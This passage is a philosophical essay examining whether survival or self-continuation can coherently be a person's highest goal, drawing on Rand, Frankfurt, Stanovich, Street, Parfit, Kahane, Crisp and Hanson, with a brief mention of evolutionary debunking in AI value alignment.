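A precondition of a goal is something a person must have in order to pursue it, while a final end is something valued for its own sake. Life could be a precondition of every goal, as step 4 has it, without being the final end, as step 5 has it. People also need oxygen to pursue any goal, but nobody lives for the sake of oxygen. A precondition may even be undesirable. Nobody can recover from flu without catching it, but a patient who wants to recover doesn't want flu. Freestone infers a goal of persisting from the need to persist, which leaves the same gap.

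Rand also argued that chains of means have to stop at some ultimate value. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, notes that most things people value, such as prosperity, seem worth having partly for the sake of something else. But the chains needn't all stop at life, since one might stop at friendship and another at knowledge.

In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer finds eight fatal flaws in Rand's argument that everyone should always do whatever promotes his own life. One is that she assumes a thing can be valuable only if it is valuable to someone. Many of her opponents think that some things are valuable without being valuable to anyone in particular, so she needs an argument against that view.

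A person doesn't always need to be alive for what she wants to happen, either. The mother with life insurance has to be alive to want her children to do well, but they may do well after she has died. If she could save them only by risking her life, putting her own survival first would defeat her goal.

### What this means for a top-level goal

If Williams is right, the wish to live derives from other wants, so it can't be a top-level goal, though it can easily look like one. A concert pianist who gives up skiing and won't use a sharp knife is protecting her hands so that she can play, even though she may seem to care about them above everything. Likewise, a person with many projects will protect her life in almost every choice she makes, and we will see that her life was a means only if she has a project worth dying for.

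Raz's view is about value, so someone could still want life unconditionally and above all else. But if he is right, she is treating life as having a value it lacks. Nagel gives her a better reason to want life for its own sake, since he thinks experience is good in itself. He doesn't claim that experience is the highest good, though, and on his view evils can perhaps outweigh it.

Frankfurt comes much closer to what people mean when they say that survival comes first. He calls self-preservation "perhaps the most commanding" of our final ends, which fits the claim that survival carries the most weight. But he also thinks people care in the same basic way about health, contact with others, and freedom from chronic suffering and endless boredom. He doesn't give survival absolute priority, since he accepts that someone may have convincing reasons to prefer to die. On his account, survival also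 isn't the single source of a person's other wants, because even an interest in projects comes partly from not wanting to be bored.

Only Rand makes life both basic and supreme, and by "life" she meant the kind of life proper to a rational being, not mere survival. In *The Ethics of Emergencies* (1963), she allowed that a man might give his life to save the woman he loves, because life without her could be unbearable. He would have no reason to do this if his ultimate value were simply to stay alive, but he has one if it is a life worth living, which depends on what that life contains.

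## Adopting self-continuation as a goal by reflection

In Frankfurt's view, people love life without deciding to. But people also adopt goals on purpose. A monk vows to be celibate and a teenager decides to become a cabinetmaker, although nobody evolved a desire for celibacy or cabinetmaking. If someone can adopt survival as her highest goal in the same way, premise 5 doesn't follow from the other four.

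A critic who calls this goal incoherent could mean that nobody can hold it, that people can hold it only for a while, or that they can hold it but have no good reason to. The third criticism could be true even if the first two are false, since a person might put survival first every day for fifty years and be wrong to do so.

### Siding with the person against the genes

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes the interests of genes from those of the person who carries them. A gene's "interest" is shorthand for whatever helps it spread, while a person's interests depend on what she wants from her own life. The two often coincide, since eating and avoiding cliffs serve both. They conflict over contraception, which can serve a couple's interests while stopping their genes from spreading. Stanovich thinks people can notice such conflicts by reasoning,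 override their automatic responses, and act in their own interests.

Survival is a natural goal for someone who puts what they care about ahead of their genes. An 80-year-old woman's genes gain very little from her living another ten years, but she may gain a great deal. Still, Stanovich's distinction doesn't make survival her main interest. People can also put other goals ahead of their genes, as a man does when he gives a kidney to a stranger.

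Stanovich adds that ideas, like chain letters, can spread without benefiting the people who hold them. Someone who picks up a goal from a book or a podcast may therefore stop serving her genes only to serve a catchy idea. Among other checks, he recommends avoiding ideas that would keep a person from adopting better ones later. A strong wish to live passes this check easily, because only a living person can change her mind, but giving survival absolute priority does badly, because survival would still outrank anything new she came to love.

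Natural selection may have given people a general ability to make judgements without shaping each judgement they make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* compares this with physics, which people do with evolved brains even though its content didn't come from evolution. The entry is about morality, but a decision to put survival first could come about in the same way.

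### Turning survival into a policy

Wanting something badly for an evening isn't enough to make it a goal. The monk has a policy that applies even on days when he feels no enthusiasm for it. The policy also settles conflicts in advance, so although he still feels sexual desire, he doesn't reconsider each time whether to act on it.

Celibacy is fairly easy to turn into a policy because it rules out only one kind of act. A monk can keep his vow perfectly and still spend the day on prayer, gardening or chess. Survival is much harder to turn into a policy, even for someone who can rank risks to her life consistently, because almost everything she does carries some risk.

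She could limit herself to activities that together carry a one-in-1,000 risk of death each year. If a day's hiking carries a risk of one in 100,000, 100 days of hiking would reach the limit. This is better than ignoring each small risk separately, because she counts them all, and it leaves her free to think about other things.

But she has to decide how large the budget should be. If survival had absolute priority, it would be zero. She chose one in 1,000 because she likes the mountains, which means she is weighing survival against something else. A policy she would accept can therefore give survival more weight than anything else, but not absolute priority.

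She also needs to know what she will do if her son is trapped in a burning house. She might make her children an exception to the policy. That is workable, but it means survival isn't always what she wants most.

### Is the body already in charge?

Perhaps nobody needs to adopt self-continuation as a goal, because every human body already has it. On one account, the mind has an outermost loop that chooses which of a person's abilities to use at any moment. The loop works to maintain homeostasis, which means keeping the body within the range in which it is alive and healthy. People who are short of salt crave salty food, people who are cold look for shelter, and most will work all year to be sure of food and a home. People may give up a religion when someone argues against it, but hardly anyone would give up eating that way. Without some such goal, the argument goes, a mind would have no principle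 for choosing between its smaller goals.

Homeostatic motives are certainly among the most robust human motives. But hunger strikers and martyrs let their bodies fail for reasons that matter more to them, so homeostasis doesn't rank strictly above everything else. Bodily needs can also interrupt other activities without being the purpose of those activities, just as a low-battery warning can interrupt any phone call even though people don't buy phones to keep them charged. Once a person is fed, warm and safe, she still has to choose between going on a date and studying for an exam.

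She doesn't need a supreme goal to make that choice. Four friends can agree on a restaurant without a fifth person in charge, and her strongest want at the time may similarly win out. Even if there is an outermost loop, it responds to signs such as hunger and cold rather than to survival itself, which is why a pilot can run short of oxygen and feel fine.

The opposite view is that people don't have fixed governing goals, because what they care about keeps changing. Some adults who grew up eating meat come to care about animals, and new parents find a kind of value in their children they could not have imagined beforehand. Many people do change in this way, but some mathematicians arrange their lives around a subject they had never heard of as small children. Their case suggests that a mind with many drives has room for a governing goal, even one acquired late.

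### Keeping the goal for a lifetime

A goal that someone acquires can also fade. Suppose a woman who puts survival first has a 5 per cent chance each year of ceasing to. The chance that she will still put it first after 20 years is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The 5 per cent figure is invented. Drift is a particular problem for this goal because a person has to pursue it for as long as she hopes to live. A cabinetmaker who loses interest at 60 has still made the cabinets, but someone who guards her health for 30 years and then takes up heavy smoking may lose much of what she was trying to secure.

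A perfectly consistent planner would try to stop her highest goal from changing, since a later self with other aims would no longer pursue it. People rarely do this, and often invite the change. Some have children partly because they expect parenthood to give them new values. A woman who puts survival first might expect that, as a mother, she would run into a burning house to save her child. Given her present goal, this is a reason not to have a child, and the more she expects to love the child, the stronger the reason. Probably few people who say that survival comes first would reason like this.

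Survival does have the advantage that a change of belief is less likely to undermine it than some other adopted goals. Someone who lives to serve God needs a new purpose if she loses her faith, but a person who lives to stay alive is unlikely to stop believing that life exists. New beliefs can still change what the goal requires. If someone with this goal comes to believe in heaven, she may expect to go on existing after her body dies, and worry less about her health.

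People protect their adopted goals largely through their surroundings. Monks live with other monks and keep to a timetable. Bryan Johnson has a strict daily routine and a public philosophy that he would probably find embarrassing to abandon. Such support can sustain a goal for decades, though it may not be enough in severe illness or depression, when even the ordinary will to live can weaken. So people can hold self-continuation as a goal, but, like marriage or sobriety, it is unstable in some of them.

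### Does an evolved wish to live give a reason to live?

Someone who held the goal all her life could still be mistaken if she had no reason to put her survival first. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution bears on such questions in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which lists six judgements that people accept in nearly every culture. The first is that if something would promote one's survival, that is a reason in favour of it. Street thinks natural selection easily explains why people accept this. Creatures with the opposite inclination would run off cliffs and seek out predators, and would leave few descendants.

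In Street's view, selection directly favoured basic tendencies to feel drawn towards certain acts, as a bird may feel a pull to feed its young. It didn't directly favour the judgement, because that requires language and reflection. The tendencies then influenced the judgements people made once they could reflect. Street suggests that chimpanzees experience acts that would promote their survival as "called for". This may credit them with too much, since a chimpanzee can feel that it must get away from a leopard without having any attitude to survival in general. But her argument still works if people formed the general judgement from narrower tendencies.

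The judgement is also only that survival gives *a* reason. Street's explanation doesn't predict that people will think this reason outranks all others.

She uses the explanation against realism, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If selection had no connection with those truths, people who trusted their values would be like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides decide their course. They might arrive, but only by luck. People couldn't correct their values by reflection either, because they can test a value only against their other values, which selection has also influenced.

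A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street thinks this is a poor explanation. We have to mention the lion to explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a lion was nearby. But we can explain why it helped them to value survival without assuming that survival is really good, because those who valued it tended to act in ways that left more offspring.

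Street concludes that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values. By her 2008 definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgements about reasons.

If Street is right, the evolutionary origin of the wish to live is no objection to it, because every value has some cause. A woman has reason to put survival first if that ranking withstands scrutiny in light of everything else she values, whether she was born with it or adopted it last year. But if she also thinks that a father who saves himself and leaves his child in a fire has acted badly, she will have to revise one of her judgements or find a relevant difference between his case and hers.

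On this view, most people have some reason to live, since most value their lives. But they share this value because humans happen to resemble one another. Street points out that if we had evolved more like social insects, we might have valued our own survival only when it helped the community.

### Coherent but eccentric

This view allows for people as strange as Guardo's example, a perfectly consistent Caligula who has conclusive reasons to torture others for fun. Someone who gave survival absolute priority would be less alarming, but she too could have conclusive reasons to do things that horrify everyone else.

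Street has defended another eccentric, a man invented by Parfit who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Street imagines a version of him, called Indy, who feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. She argues that Indy no longer seems so obviously irrational when we picture him in this much detail.

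The philosopher Richard Chappell objects, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy seems reasonable only because his Tuesday pain doesn't make him suffer in the ordinary way. Chappell therefore has Indy choose between suffering moderately on Wednesday and suffering intensely on Tuesday, while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday so that his detachment never begins. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he looks as irrational as Parfit's original character.

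Nagel's example of a permanent coma similarly tests the view that bodily survival comes before everything else. Someone who held this view would be consistent in choosing ten years in the coma over nine ordinary years, but hardly anyone else would find that choice appealing.

Street could say that her choice seems odd only because we don't share her values. That is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't settle whether she is making a mistake, because Parfit and other realists think that people can have reasons to care about things regardless of what they value.

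### Self-interest and impartial concern

Some realists think evolution undermines certain values much more than others. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it equally convincing that a person should do what is best for herself and that she should do what is best for everyone, but he could not reconcile the two principles. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution settles the matter in favour of impartiality. Selection can explain why people favour themselves and their relatives, so the strength of that conviction is no sign that it is true. They don't think selection can explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally. People could have reached that belief by reasoning, an ability that helps them survive but can also lead them to truths that don't help them survive.

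If they are right, a person who puts her own survival first is relying on a belief whose origin is suspect. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that their argument applies to the wrong belief. Selection plausibly explains the belief that a person has *some* reason to look after herself, but impartial concern implies that too, since she is one of the people who count. Egoism is the much stronger claim that she has reason to promote *only* her own good. Selection probably didn't favour egoism, because pure egoists would have done badly in small groups whose members knew and depended on one another.

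The same is true of survival. Selection can explain why people think their lives matter, but not why anyone would think her own life matters more than the lives of all her children. So the more extreme the goal is, the harder it is to discredit by pointing to evolution. This doesn't make the goal a good one, since people can get bad ideas from many other places.

Kahane's main objection is that the argument for impartiality defeats itself. Anyone who wants to promote everyone's good equally needs to know what is good or bad for people, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer think suffering is bad. But selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains favouritism, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few young. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which leaves impartial people with nothing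 to promote. If it isn't enough, it doesn't discredit self-interest either.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had answered that if evolution discredits every theory of what is good for people, it gives us no reason to prefer one to another. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that someone brainwashed them into admiring him, they can't simply go back to their old disagreement.

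A realist might say that we know suffering is bad because we feel how bad it is, and that this feeling is evidence whatever its evolutionary history. That defence is plausible, but it works less well for survival because nobody has ever felt how bad it is to be dead. The closest equivalent is Nagel's view that experience is good in itself, which doesn't put survival above everything else.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, agrees with Kahane that pure egoism resists the evolutionary argument. He adds that the usefulness of arithmetic doesn't give us any reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. But he has come to doubt self-interest anyway, by comparing two choices:

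- If two outcomes differ only in that one contains more happiness, he thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose it.
- If they differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better, he is much less sure that he has a reason to favour himself.

In the second choice, the only thing in Crisp's favour is that he is himself, and he thinks personal identity is a rather insecure basis for a reason. This is an even bigger problem for self-continuation than for ordinary egoism. An egoist at least wants a good life, whereas someone who wants survival above all wants her life to go on being hers, however good or bad it is. But Crisp's doubt also applies to loving one's own daughter more than an equally happy child next door, and many people will reject the doubt rather than give up that love.

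### Which origins to embrace

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks which of her origins a person should embrace and which she should treat as sources of error. At one extreme, she accepts every influence on her past choices, however random. At the other, she sees herself as a product of natural selection on both genes and ideas, and rejects anything in herself that won't help her descendants flourish in the long run. Hanson can't find a satisfactory principle for stopping in between, and feels pulled towards the second extreme.

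If she went that far, her wish to live would become a means to her descendants' success. A woman of 80 who could no longer help her family would then have to regard her own wish to live as an error. Stanovich starts from the same conflict between genes and people but sides with the people.

One of Hanson's readers asked whether anyone really wants to win at natural selection. Suppose your descendants become mouse-like animals without higher intelligence, and aliens who are fond of them carry them all over the galaxy. Or suppose they remain intelligent, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents are more successful by evolutionary standards, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants, as most people surely would.

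The lack of an exact principle is also a weak reason to choose an extreme. Nobody can say exactly how many hours of work a week are too many, but people don't conclude that they must work all the time or never. On Street's account, people can judge particular cases by testing each value against their others. Someone who does this might decide to keep her wish to live and try to get rid of her fear of spiders.

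### Weakening a value without giving it up

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider how evolutionary arguments should affect the values people try to give AI systems. They compare such arguments to learning that you once took a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. Similarly, a successful evolutionary argument makes a person less confident in a value without showing that the value is mistaken.

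Less confidence can mean less weight. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent confident that she should count her own life as equal to ten strangers' lives, and 40 per cent confident that she should count it as equal to one. If she averages the two views, her life counts as

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

An evolutionary argument then halves her confidence in the partial view, to 30 per cent. The average falls to 3.7, so she still favours herself. If she instead follows whichever view she thinks more likely, the weight drops from ten to one. Dale and Saad see problems with both methods. Averaging requires a way to compare amounts of value across moral theories, while following the likelier view ignores how much is at stake if that view is wrong.

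They also argue that even if reasons depend on a person's attitudes, as Street holds, facts about a value's history can still count against it. Their example is a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if she reflected on it with full information, including facts about evolution. Those facts are evidence against her belief, even if her own attitudes determine what is wrong.

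The wish to put survival first could fail in the same way. One woman might learn that her dread of death grew out of fears that helped her ancestors have children, and find that she no longer wants to organise her life around it. Her sister might learn the same facts, think them over for years, and want to live as much as ever. On Street's view, the sister would still have a reason to put her survival first.
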